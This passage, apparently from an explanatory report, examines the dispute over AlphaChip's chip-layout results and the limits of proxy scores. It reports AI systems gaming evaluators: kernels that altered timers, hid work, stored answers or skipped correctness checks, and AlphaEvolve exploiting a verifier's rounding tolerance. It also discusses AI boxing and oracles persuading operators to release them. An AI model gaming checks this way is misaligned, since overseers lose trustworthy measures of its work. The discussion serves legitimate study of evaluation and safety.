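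AlphaChip's best-known user outside Google is MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. Google DeepMind says MediaTek extended AlphaChip to speed up work on its most advanced chips and improve their power, performance and area. In a statement that Google published, MediaTek said it combined the method with the industry's best practices. Neither company named a chip or gave measurements.

Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, says that TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including AI companies, trading firms and universities, and that customers can now install them in their own data centres.

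## Do AlphaChip's results hold up?

Google has manufactured several generations of chips that contain AlphaChip's layouts, so the method can produce usable layouts. Two separate questions are whether other methods would have produced better ones and whether anyone outside Google can check the results. People on both sides of the dispute have often treated evidence about one of these questions as if it settled the others.

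### How the dispute unfolded

Andrew Kahng, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, reviewed the AlphaChip paper for *Nature* and wrote a commentary that the journal published alongside it. He wrote that the results could "seem magical" to experienced chip designers. He then led the best-known attempt to reproduce them. In 2023, *Communications of the ACM* reported his team's conclusion that human experts and simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip in most of the cases the team tried.

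| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | *Nature* publishes the AlphaChip paper and Kahng's commentary |
| January 2022 | Google begins releasing the code, under the name Circuit Training |
| February 2022 | A Google committee declines to publish an internal paper that disputes the results |
| 2022 | Google fires Satrajit Chatterjee, one of the internal critics, who sues |
| March 2023 | Kahng presents the San Diego study at ISPD |
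| June 2023 | Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, posts a critique |
| September 2023 | *Nature* adds a warning to the paper and retracts Kahng's commentary |
| September 2024 | *Nature* publishes an addendum and removes the warning |
| November 2024 | Markov's critique appears in *Communications of the ACM*, and AlphaChip's authors reply |
| December 2025 | A journal accepts the San Diego team's updated study |

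### The challenge inside Google

In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) describes *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished paper by Chatterjee and other Google researchers. The paper compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing on 20 TPU modules and 17 older public circuits. The researchers allowed annealing two more kinds of move than AlphaChip's team had, so that it could move a macro far across the chip in one step. Annealing then beat AlphaChip's score in less time.

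According to Goldie and colleagues, the Google committee concluded that the draft's experiments did not support its claims. They say they gave the committee scripts that produced much better AlphaChip results than the draft reported, and that these results beat the draft's improved annealing.

Chatterjee's lawsuit accuses Google of wrongful termination. In a complaint filed in February 2023, he alleged that flaws in the original comparison had favoured AlphaChip and that fairer tests gave "decidedly mixed" results. He also alleged fraud. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's court declaration that Chatterjee had told her he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. These claims come from parties to a lawsuit and concern experiments that outsiders can't repeat, so they carry less weight than the tests that followed.

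### What the San Diego team tested

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used three open-source designs: Ariane, with 133 macros; BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220; and MemPool Group, with 324. They prepared each design for two manufacturing processes, 45 nanometres and the newer 12 nanometres, which gave six test cases.

They compared Google's released code with simulated annealing, a commercial tool from Cadence, the academic program RePlAce, Nvidia's AutoDMP and layouts by engineers at IBM, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego. They ran 320 copies of simulated annealing for 12.5 hours and kept the best layout. Cadence's software then completed every layout, including the final wire routes. The measurements in the 2021 paper came from an earlier stage, when the routes were still approximate.

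The table gives results for the 45-nanometre versions. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Ariane wire (m) | MemPool wire (m) | BlackParrot wire (m) | BlackParrot total slack (ns) | BlackParrot proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 4.89 | 123.3 | 36.8 | 1,041 | 1.021 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.01 | 125.7 | 30.9 | 1,840 | 0.921 |
| Human experts | 4.68 | 107.6 | 25.9 | 322 | 1.275 |
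| Cadence | 4.06 | 102.9 | 23.1 | 356 | 1.022 |
| AutoDMP | 3.76 | 111.0 | 23.4 | 1,183 | 1.007 |
| RePlAce | 4.61 | No result | 33.0 | 6,723 | 1.346 |

Annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in five of the six cases and had a better proxy score in four, while AlphaChip had better total slack in four. Goldie and colleagues point out that even this weakened AlphaChip beat RePlAce, the leading academic program when they published. They are right about the proxy score, but RePlAce used less wire in three of the four cases it completed.

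The BlackParrot columns also show that a layout with a better proxy cost can have worse final measurements. The human layout has a much worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's, yet it uses 30 per cent less wire and has less than a third of the lateness. Cheng and colleagues ranked 15 good AlphaChip layouts of Ariane by proxy cost and by each final measurement, then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on only half. For wire length it was 0.26, so the layout with the better proxy cost had the shorter wires in about 63 per cent of pairs. For total slack it was 0.05, barely better than chance.

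Goldie and colleagues object that the test covered one circuit in an old manufacturing process and left out any layout with a proxy cost above 0.9, which excludes most of the study's own results. Restricting the range does tend to lower a correlation. But a placer must choose among good layouts at the end of its search, and the test suggests that the proxy is a poor guide for that choice.

The team also tested the methods on 17 public circuits from 2004. Annealing had a better proxy score than AlphaChip on all 17 and a shorter estimated wire length on 16. RePlAce had a better proxy score than both on every circuit. Markov attributes AlphaChip's weakness to its basic design. AlphaChip never moves a macro after placing it, while annealing can keep swapping and shifting them. The grid also forces small macros apart, which lengthens the wires between them.

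### What *Nature* did

On 20 September 2023, *Nature*'s editors noted on the paper that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the journal was investigating. They retracted Kahng's commentary the next day. He had changed his assessment of the work since writing it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*.

Goldie and colleagues say the investigation ended in April 2024, after a second round of peer review. They quote a message from one of the journal's editors, who proposed an addendum instead of a correction because "there is little that actually needs correcting". The addendum appeared that September.

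*Nature* therefore let the paper's claims stand. Its decision carries some weight because the reviewers knew of the criticisms, but it doesn't replace a comparison that other researchers can run.

### The authors' objections and the second study

Goldie and colleagues argue that the San Diego team never tested AlphaChip as *Nature* described it. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues answered with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which went through two rounds of peer review. The table compares the conditions in the three papers. An experience collector is a copy of the program that plays the game to generate training data.

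| | *Nature* paper | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU modules | None | Google's released network, trained on 20 TPU modules |
| Experience collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training iterations | – | 200 | 400 |
| Process (nanometres) | 7 or newer | 45 and 12 | 45, 12 and 7 |

Goldie and colleagues object that the 2023 study did not pre-train AlphaChip, which they compare to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. The San Diego team said at the time that Google had released neither the TPU modules nor the code for pre-training. Google's engineers had also written, in their notes on Ariane, that training from scratch gave results as good as or better than those in the paper. Goldie and colleagues answer that pre-training only means running the program on several examples, which the code always allowed.

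Google released a pre-trained network in 2024, and the updated study shows that it helps. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, AlphaChip used 31 per cent less wire with the network than without it. On the 7-nanometre MemPool Group, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained version produced a usable layout. So AlphaChip's authors were right that the 2023 study had understated what it could do. But on the same BlackParrot circuit, annealing still used 13 per cent less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip, and human experts used 22 per cent less.

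**Computing power.** Both sides cite the same 2022 paper by Google researchers. Goldie and colleagues use it to show that more GPUs give better layouts, but it tested no more than eight, the number San Diego used. Cheng and colleagues cite its recommendation of the eight-GPU set-up and its finding that extra collectors speed up training without improving the result. They also ran AlphaChip on Google's 7-nanometre version of Ariane, the only circuit for which Google has released data, and reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 of Google's best published run. This is good evidence that they set up the program properly and gave it enough computing power, at least for a circuit of that size.

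**Convergence.** Training has converged when further practice brings little improvement. Goldie and colleagues examined the four training records that the San Diego team had put online in 2023 and concluded that two runs had gone wrong partway through and two had stopped too early. Cheng and colleagues doubled the length of training and retried failed runs on the larger circuits up to twice, but some runs still failed. On one circuit, one run succeeded and another failed with the same machine, settings and random seed.

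**Test circuits.** Goldie and colleagues say that 45- and 12-nanometre designs don't represent modern chips, so the updated study added 7-nanometre versions of all three designs. It also used Google's Ariane data to build a circuit with four copies of Ariane and 532 macros in total because, according to the *Nature* addendum, Google has used AlphaChip on modules with more than 500. For this circuit, annealing produced a layout with an estimated wire length 12 per cent shorter than pre-trained AlphaChip's. Annealing took 10 hours, compared with 189 for AlphaChip.

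AlphaChip's developers also thought it unfair to compare it with a commercial tool released after their paper. Cheng and colleagues reran the 7-nanometre Ariane with the 2019 version of Cadence's tool. The resulting layout used 13 per cent less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's, although AlphaChip's total slack was somewhat better.

### Results of the second study

The three designs and three processes gave nine test cases. Annealing used less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of them and had a better proxy score in six. AlphaChip had the better proxy score on MemPool Group, the largest design, in all three processes. It also had better total slack than annealing in more than half of the cases. Cadence's tool used the least wire in eight cases. The human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs.

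The difference in cost was much greater. Pre-trained AlphaChip ran for 64 hours on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, and annealing ran for 11. At the Google Cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, that comes to about $2,100 for AlphaChip and $36 for annealing. Cadence's tool took 20 minutes, but it needs a commercial licence.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the results vary by chance. They trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, and the total slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Three runs with the same random seed gave 164, 228 and 355. Across ten annealing runs, the slack ranged from 37 to 141. The 2021 paper gave a single timing result for each of its five TPU modules, so chance may account for some of the differences it reported between AlphaChip and the human designers.

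The updated study has its own limits. Its main results don't include the version of AlphaChip that uses DREAMPlace, which Goldie and colleagues recommend, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to test the method as first published. They ran the DREAMPlace version separately and put the results online, but left them out of the paper on the reviewers' advice. They also had no TPU modules to test, and a network trained on TPU modules may do better on the next TPU than on an unrelated processor.

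Even so, the study's experiments answer most of the objections and mostly confirm the earlier ranking. There is little evidence that AlphaChip is better than the alternatives on circuits that outsiders can test.

### The undisclosed starting coordinates

The San Diego team also found that Google's code expects an initial position for every component on the chip, and the 2021 paper doesn't mention this. Google had obtained the positions from a commercial Synopsys tool. The program uses them to cluster the standard cells before the game starts.

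A good initial layout could help because it shows which cells belong near each other. If the program groups cells that later need to sit far apart, no arrangement of the macros can avoid long wires. So some of AlphaChip's success might be due to the commercial tool. Goldie and colleagues reply that the policy never sees the layout's coordinates, and that the program used them only to even out cluster sizes.

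In 2023 Cheng and colleagues tested this by replacing Ariane's coordinates with useless ones that put every component at the same point. They tried three different points, and the layouts made with the real coordinates had 7 to 10 per cent less wire.

Goldie and colleagues call this test contrived, because placing everything at one point makes the balancing step produce bad clusters. They skipped that step instead and set the clustering program to make more even clusters from the start. On one module of a sixth-generation TPU, this reduced wire length by 0.8 per cent and made total slack about 5 per cent worse, so removing the coordinates made little difference.

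The addendum's ablation, a test in which researchers remove one component to see what it contributes, appears to be the same experiment. In a comment under Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, a reader objected that the experiment covers a single new module, which has between a quarter and a twelfth as much wire as the modules in the 2021 paper. The module is also sparsely filled, so even a poor method might lay it out well.

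The San Diego team's later work supports the authors on this point. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, AlphaChip used 3 to 8 per cent more wire with the real coordinates than with useless ones or none. That difference is probably noise, but the benefit seen in 2023 did not recur. The coordinates are therefore unlikely to explain AlphaChip's results, though the evidence comes from only two designs. The published description still left out a step that the code performed, which mattered for anyone trying to repeat the work.

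### What Google's own use shows

Goldie and colleagues regard AlphaChip's use in Google's chips as the strongest evidence for the method. They argue that Google would never accept worse layouts in a multibillion-dollar project like a TPU just to protect a research paper. Markov had suggested that Google might be using AlphaChip out of loyalty to its own product, on modules that don't limit the chip's speed. No one has produced evidence of this.

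He also offered a less damaging explanation. Engineers revise a module many times, and a network trained on earlier versions may adapt quickly to a new one. Google's claims and the San Diego results could then both be true, since AlphaChip could be useful to Google's TPU engineers even if annealing does better on circuits AlphaChip wasn't trained on.

AlphaChip's layouts passed the engineers' checks and went into working products. This doesn't prove that AlphaChip was the best choice, because nobody manufactured the same chip with a rival layout. Google's blind comparison with commercial programs tests this directly, and it would be strong evidence if outsiders could see the layouts and measurements.

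### Who has an interest in the outcome

Kahng reviewed the 2021 paper and praised it in print before he led the study that contradicted it. He is also the senior author of RePlAce, one of the methods that Google's researchers reported beating with AlphaChip. He declined to say whether *Nature* should retract the paper, leaving that to the journal and Google.

Markov disclosed that he wrote his doctoral dissertation under Kahng. In June 2023 he listed Meta as his employer and Synopsys among his former employers. Goldie and colleagues say he was a senior employee at Synopsys when they wrote their reply in 2024. Synopsys sells software that competes with AlphaChip.

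They also say Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines* and didn't disclose it. His argument relies on agreement between that paper and the San Diego study. He presented the two papers as independent evaluations and described the research groups he compared as "nonoverlapping". If he helped write one of them, he was partly judging his own work. The San Diego results don't depend on his article, so the allegation doesn't weaken them.

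Jeff Dean, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who wrote the reply, have interests too. Dean is Google's chief scientist, and AlphaChip's success reflects well on Google's research and chips. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google in 2022, and by late 2024 both were at Google DeepMind and Stanford. They later founded Ricursive, which develops AI for chip design, so they have a financial stake in the reputation of this kind of method.

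### What outsiders can check

Google's release lets anyone train AlphaChip from scratch or start from the pre-trained network. The programs that place the clusters and calculate the proxy score come as compiled binaries without source code. Goldie and colleagues say this was to make them run faster. The San Diego team worked out how both behave and published its own versions, but used Google's binary for the final scores.

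The paper and the code also use different weights for congestion and density. The paper sets both to 0.01, while the code defaults to 0.5 for congestion and 1 for density. Google engineers advised the San Diego team to use 0.5 for both. The team compared all three settings on two of the 2004 circuits, and annealing beat AlphaChip each time.

Nobody outside Google can repeat the main experiment in the 2021 paper, because the TPU modules are secret. A second Google team reproduced the results before the code came out, but Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. Google has published some results on open circuits, including Ariane in the original paper and designs from a 2015 contest in a follow-up. When *Communications of the ACM* asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results in 2024, neither provided any.

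The San Diego team's first study had a similar problem. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the circuit files behind its main results and never received them. Cheng and colleagues later explained that they could not recreate the clustered versions because the clustering program gives different results each time. They fixed this for the updated study and published its code, scripts and data, though the 12-nanometre process is proprietary. Researchers elsewhere have reproduced the updated study's annealing results. Outsiders can therefore check the evidence against AlphaChip much more fully than the evidence in its favour.

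### Learned placers since AlphaChip

Researchers have continued to develop placers that learn. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists several that change the parts of AlphaChip that critics criticized. ChiPFormer learns from stored layouts before working on a new circuit, EfficientPlace adds Monte Carlo tree search, and MaskRegulate adjusts a complete layout instead of building one from scratch.

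Published results make it hard to tell how these systems compare with the tools engineers use. Cheng and colleagues looked at about a dozen learned placers published since 2021 and found that nearly all reported results only on old contest circuits, without measuring timing or power after routing. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University who has tracked such benchmarks for over 20 years, reports that AlphaChip uses 35 per cent more wire than RePlAce on them, while annealing uses 17 per cent more. His AlphaChip figures come from the San Diego team, so they do not independently confirm that team's results.

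The same kinds of circuit were still standard in 2026. *See it to Place it* (2026), which uses a language model that can read images to guide ChiPFormer, tests the combination on contest circuits from 2004 and 2005 and on Ariane. Its developers froze the macros before DREAMPlace added the standard cells. When they let DREAMPlace move the macros too, it moved them so far that the final layout gave little information about the learned placer.

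## Can a system win the game and miss the real goal?

Whether winning the game achieves the real goal depends on the evaluator. An AlphaChip layout can score well and still make a poor module, but a completed AlphaTensor game proves that the resulting algorithm is correct.

### What a high score guarantees

The table ranks evaluators from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Evaluator | What a high score guarantees | Where the three systems use it |
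|---|---|---|
| Exact identity | The design is correct for every input | AlphaTensor's multiplication methods |
| Exhaustive tests | The design is correct for every input, provided the tests cover every case | AlphaDev's fixed sorts |
| Sampled tests | The design is correct on the inputs tested | AlphaDev's VarInt decoder, with 80 inputs |
| Physical measurement | The design performed about this well on those machines at that time | Running times in AlphaDev and AlphaTensor |
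| Proxy score | The estimate is good, though the design may not be | AlphaChip's layouts |

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev appear more than once because their teams scored correctness and speed differently. Measurement ranks below sampled testing because a correct answer on a given input stays correct, while timing the same program again usually gives a different number.

Even a proof covers only the property that the score describes, so it didn't stop AlphaTensor from finding methods with large rounding errors.

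### Why stronger search makes a weak evaluator worse

Suppose a program generates 1,000 designs at random and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the design's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of any score is quality. The winning design therefore has an average quality of 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the evaluator were perfect.

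The winner tends to be a design that is both good and lucky, and a longer search finds luckier ones:

| Designs tried | Best score | True quality of that design | Quality with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this example, more search still produces better designs, but the score overstates the winner's quality by a growing margin, from 1.1 points after 10 designs to 3.4 after a million.

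Under these assumptions, the winner's quality equals the quality of the design a perfect evaluator would pick, multiplied by the correlation between score and quality, which is 0.71 here. If the error variance rises from 1 to 9, the correlation falls to 0.32. The top-scoring design out of 1,000 then has an average score of about 10 but an average quality of only 1.0, so the less accurate evaluator gives its winner a higher score.

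Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution, but a faulty evaluator can make them more often. Suppose one design in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score, whatever its quality. A search of 100 designs usually misses the bug, and the winner's quality averages 1.6. A search of 1,000 lowers that average to about 1.0, because it has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one design that triggers the bug, and such a design then wins.

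The same thing happens if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If quality has no such tail, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error. As the search grows, the winner's expected quality falls back towards that of a design picked at random. If quality has the heavy tail and the errors are mild, the top score nearly always belongs to an excellent design.

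The independence assumption also matters because a learning system generates new designs that resemble its earlier successes. Once it has found a flaw in the evaluator, it produces more designs that exploit that flaw. Some errors are harmless, however. A clock that runs 10 per cent slow changes every design's measured time by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same.

Engineers can reduce random errors by measuring again. Averaging four measurements of each design cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the winner's quality from 2.3 to 2.9. Both DeepMind teams did something similar when they timed their best candidates on extra machines. Repeating a proxy calculation doesn't help, because it gives the same number each time.

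### Programs that exploit the test

Specification gaming, which machine-learning researchers often call reward hacking, means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the intended problem. Many recent examples come from GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one calculation on a graphics processor. Language models now write these programs, and an evaluator checks each program's answers and times how long it takes to run.

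In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and improve kernels. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside programmers soon tried them, and one found that a kernel with a huge claimed speed-up was about three times slower than the code it was meant to beat. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company tightened the evaluation and said it would revise its results.

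Mathematicians have run into the same problem. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Tao described one search for a polygon in which every corner is exactly the same distance from four other corners. Their verifier tolerated tiny rounding differences, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the differences in distance fell within that tolerance. Anyone looking at the points could see that they did not solve the problem. Tao suggested remedies including exact arithmetic, which would move the evaluator to the top of the scale.

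*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, shows how common such exploits can be. Its developers used automatic checks and language-model reviewers, which rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent of the total. These were the four most common exploits:

| Exploit | What the kernel did | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculated with less precise numbers, then converted the result to the required format | 6.4% |
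| Altered timer | Replaced the timing function with one that reported a shorter time | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | Ran work on a separate queue that the timer didn't record | 2.5% |
| Stored answers | Saved the correct results during the correctness check and returned them during timing | 1.6% |

An engineer who can tolerate less precision might want the first kind of kernel, but the other three only make the calculation look faster.

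Sometimes a program produces the correct output, but not in the intended way. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six exploits that researchers saw while training a language model by reinforcement learning. One program called the standard routine it was supposed to replace. Another used the standard routine to compute the result, then passed it through a new kernel that only copied it. Others defined a kernel and never ran it, or ran one and ignored the result. Testing the output can't expose these programs, so someone has to inspect the code or check where the computation takes place.

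Kernels can interfere with an evaluator in more ways than AlphaTensor's methods can. A kernel is a program that may run in the same process as the code that checks and times it. An AlphaTensor move is three lists of numbers, which can't replace a timer. AlphaDev's candidates are also programs, but they can use only a few kinds of simple instruction.

### How well placement proxies predict the finished chip

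A chip layout can't tamper with its evaluator either. But placement scores estimate only some of the qualities engineers want, and they do so before later steps have changed the design.

Three recent studies measured the gap. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all with good proxy costs, and ran them through the full design process. Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, made 20 layouts of each of ten circuits by varying the settings of a conventional placement program. They compared estimates from several stages with the timing after detailed routing. *EGGPlacer* (2026) presents a placer based on a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. Its developers tested four versions of it on 20 circuits and compared wirelength estimates from two placement programs with the final wirelength.

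Half-perimeter wirelength is the rectangle-based estimate that AlphaChip also uses.

| Study | Early estimate | Final quantity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | AlphaChip's proxy cost | Wire length | 0.40 |
| Cheng and colleagues | AlphaChip's proxy cost | Power | 0.32 |
| Cheng and colleagues | AlphaChip's proxy cost | Total slack | 0.09 |
| Cheng and colleagues | AlphaChip's proxy cost | Worst slack | 0.05 |
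| Chen and Han | Half-perimeter wirelength | Worst slack | −0.03 |
| Chen and Han | Worst slack after approximate routing | Worst slack | 0.86 |
| *EGGPlacer* | Half-perimeter wirelength from DREAMPlace | Wire length | 0.66 |
| *EGGPlacer* | Half-perimeter wirelength from OpenROAD | Wire length | 0.92 |

Cheng and colleagues used Kendall's correlation and the other two studies used Spearman's, which usually gives higher values for the same data. The figures are therefore best compared within each study.

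The estimates predict wire length far better than timing. With Kendall's correlation converted to Pearson's, the earlier formula implies that choosing the best of 1,000 layouts by AlphaChip's proxy would improve wire length by about 1.9 standard deviations but worst timing slack by only 0.3. A perfect evaluator would improve either by 3.2. These figures assume normal distributions and apply to layouts like the 30 in the test, which already had good scores.

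*RollPlace* justifies wirelength as a target by its "strong correlation with actual routing length", and the result for OpenROAD supports this. But the OpenROAD estimate was made after the program had placed the standard cells, and it came from the same software that later routed the wires. Many learned placers optimise only the wirelength between macros, which *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) warns is a poorer guide to the finished chip than an estimate that includes the cells.

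The *EGGPlacer* tests show that the macro-only estimate can mislead. Layouts from the learned placer EfficientPlace had about 40 per cent less estimated wire between macros than *EGGPlacer*'s, but 17 per cent more total wire after routing. A tight arrangement of macros can leave too little room, or badly shaped gaps, for the standard cells.

The evidence on congestion is mixed. *Order Matters* (2026) found that layouts with shorter estimated wire length could also be less congested, most clearly on one contest circuit, bigblue4. *See it to Place it* found that when its method shortened the wires, congestion rose or fell only slightly. Both papers used estimates of congestion.

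Chen and Han's timing result may overstate the problem. All their layouts came from one program and may resemble one another, which tends to lower a correlation, and worst slack depends on a single signal. But Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* after testing six AI placers. According to Chen and Han, that benchmark found a correlation of only −0.08 between macro wirelength and worst slack. All six placers produced worse chips overall than OpenROAD's built-in program, which also accounts for how the circuit's parts are organised and how data moves between them.

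Optimising against an estimate can also make the estimate less accurate. *EGGPlacer* uses a neural network to predict temperature and steers its layouts towards cooler predictions. When the developers steered for both temperature and wirelength, the network predicted an average drop in peak temperature of 1.02 °C, but a detailed simulation showed a drop of only 0.28 °C. They suspect that the combined steering pushed layouts beyond the range in which the network was reliable. Optimisation does not always have this effect, since the network's errors became smaller when they steered for temperature alone.

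### When people can repair the evaluator

One reply to these cases is that people usually find the flaw and fix the evaluator, so specification gaming is mainly a nuisance during development. Sakana's case supports this, and newer benchmarks are designed with such failures in mind. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes defences against exploits in its specification, such as requiring the submitted kernel to do the work itself and the evaluator to keep control of the measurements. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests kernels in a setting close to a complete AI framework and runs the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel can't reach.

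Fixing a benchmark can leave other flaws in place. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrected the code that an earlier benchmark used for comparison and added hidden tests, but an audit by two language models still confirmed six exploits in the submitted kernels.

Repair works best when a failure is obvious and someone can run a better check before using the design. A chip that uses 3 per cent more power than necessary doesn't raise suspicion the way a hundredfold speed-up does. Selection error is even harder to notice, because the evaluator may have no bug. In the worked example, the scores are right on average across all 1,000 designs and wrong mainly for the winner, so only a fresh measurement of the winner would reveal the error.

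Chip designers can check a layout better by completing its detailed routing, but this takes much longer than calculating its wirelength. In Chen and Han's tests, detailed routing took 3.7 hours per layout, while calculating the wirelength took less than 36 seconds. Stopping after approximate routing took 12 minutes and still predicted the final timing well. For 10,000 layouts, stopping there would take 2,000 hours of computing instead of 37,000.

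A network trained on results from this stage estimates timing almost immediately. On five circuits outside its training data, the method reduced worst slack by 22 per cent and total slack by 51 per cent compared with OpenROAD's built-in placer. The new estimate is still a proxy. Its Kendall correlation is 0.31, which means that it ranks about 66 per cent of pairs correctly. The same network ranked 57 per cent correctly when trained on timing estimates made before routing.

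Chen and colleagues tried to learn the score from human work instead. They blame poorly designed rewards for the gap between learned placers and experts, so they trained two reward models on 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single circuit. On Ariane, one model picked the expert's choice almost every time. But it had fitted the examples too closely, and a placer trained with it produced worse wiring and timing than a placer trained with the other model.

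Engineers can also keep the quick score and use the slow check only at the end. In the worked example, suppose they take the ten designs with the highest scores, measure each one perfectly and keep the best. Its quality averages about 3.0, which closes most of the gap between the top scorer alone (2.3) and the design a perfect evaluator would pick (3.2).

Having ten finalists helps less if they share a flaw, which is likely when a learning system has settled on one way to score well. *DiversePlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a macro placer designed to avoid this. The placer earns a bonus for layouts that differ from its earlier ones, but only if their estimated wirelength is close to the best found. It then keeps a varied set of good candidates, so if one arrangement causes congestion later, the engineers have others to try.

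## Does a closed training environment make a system safe?

Flawed evaluators lead to bad designs and false scores. AI safety researchers also worry about systems that deceive their operators, resist being switched off or break into other computers in pursuit of a goal. A training environment that really is closed gives strong protection against such behaviour, but few practical systems are as closed as a game of chess. Closing the environment also does nothing to prevent a faulty or harmful design.

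### The argument step by step

The case for safety through closure has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system receives no information about the world outside the game.
2. It can take no action outside the game.
3. Its score depends only on the states of the game.
4. Training strengthens a behaviour only if that behaviour raises the score.
5. Therefore, training gives the system no knowledge of people or outside machines, no way to affect them and nothing to gain from doing so.

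Let d be the finished design and w the state of everything outside the game, including the operators. In a closed environment, the score depends only on the design, S = f(d). Two players that produce the same design get the same score even if one also affects w, so training can't favour that one. If the outside world influences the score, then S = f(d, w). A player can then raise its score by producing designs that change w, and training will reinforce whatever causes that change.

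In the three-block wiring game, a layout with two cells of wire scores −2 whatever the engineer thinks of it. If the engineer adds a rating from 0 to 2 for how good the layout looks, a neat layout with three cells of wire and a rating of 2 scores −1, while an odd-looking one with two cells and a rating of 0 still scores −2. Training then rewards layouts that please the engineer, even though the only information the system receives about the engineer is a number.

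The premise about training is only roughly true, because a network can learn behaviors that never affected its score. But in a fully closed game, those behaviors can only involve game states, since the network has no other inputs.

### What the argument rules out

A system can deceive its operators only if it has some representation of them, a channel for reaching them, and training that favoured deception or at least left room for it. AlphaTensor's network meets none of these conditions when its score is just the number of moves. It takes in an array of numbers and outputs three lists of numbers. No choice of lists sends a message or opens a file, so the worst the network could do is play badly, even if its internal computations were very strange.

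The argument that a closed training environment makes a system safe doesn't cover the quality of its designs. AlphaTensor trained in a closed game and still produced methods with large rounding errors. AlphaChip's game is also closed, and it can produce a layout that wastes power.

A closed training environment also doesn't protect against harmful purposes. In a game where each move adds an atom to a molecule and the score is an estimate of the molecule's toxicity, a good player would design poisons, even if the game were perfectly closed. The system would have no plan to harm anyone, and the people who chose the score would be responsible for the danger.

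### Oracles

Philosophers discussed a looser form of confinement, the oracle, well before these systems existed. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions and leaves people to decide what to do with the answers. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle, including physical isolation (often called boxing) and limits on which questions people may ask. They also considered utility indifference, which means arranging a system's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a particular event. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

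The closure argument applies much less well to an oracle than to a game player. An oracle can act only by answering questions, but its answers reach people, and it may know a lot about them. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore had to consider social engineering, in which the oracle talks its operators into something they would otherwise refuse, such as releasing it. AlphaZero can't attempt this because it knows nothing about people and can't use language.

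Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* records an objection to the idea that an oracle only answers questions. Few of the many beliefs a system could form about a question are correct, so a system that reliably reaches correct ones must be selecting them. That selection is an optimisation process with a goal.

This is a fair point about oracles, but it applies equally to AlphaTensor, which searches very hard for short solutions. Optimisation threatens the operators only if the system can use people or machines to reach its target. A TensorGame player has only tensors to work with, whereas an oracle that forecasts the economy might forecast better with more computers, or if its own answers made the economy easier to predict.

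### AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) relied on bounded tasks more than on confinement for safety. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, such as translation, engineering design, and the development of new services. Agents would be one kind of product among others. He argued that reinforcement learning systems do not seek rewards and need not produce agents, and that even superintelligent systems could safely provide design and planning services.

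Drexler agreed that restricting a system's information and resources limits what it can do, but he did not think a system had to lack knowledge to be safe. He argued that a translation system, which benefits from broad knowledge of the world, can have that knowledge and still only translate.

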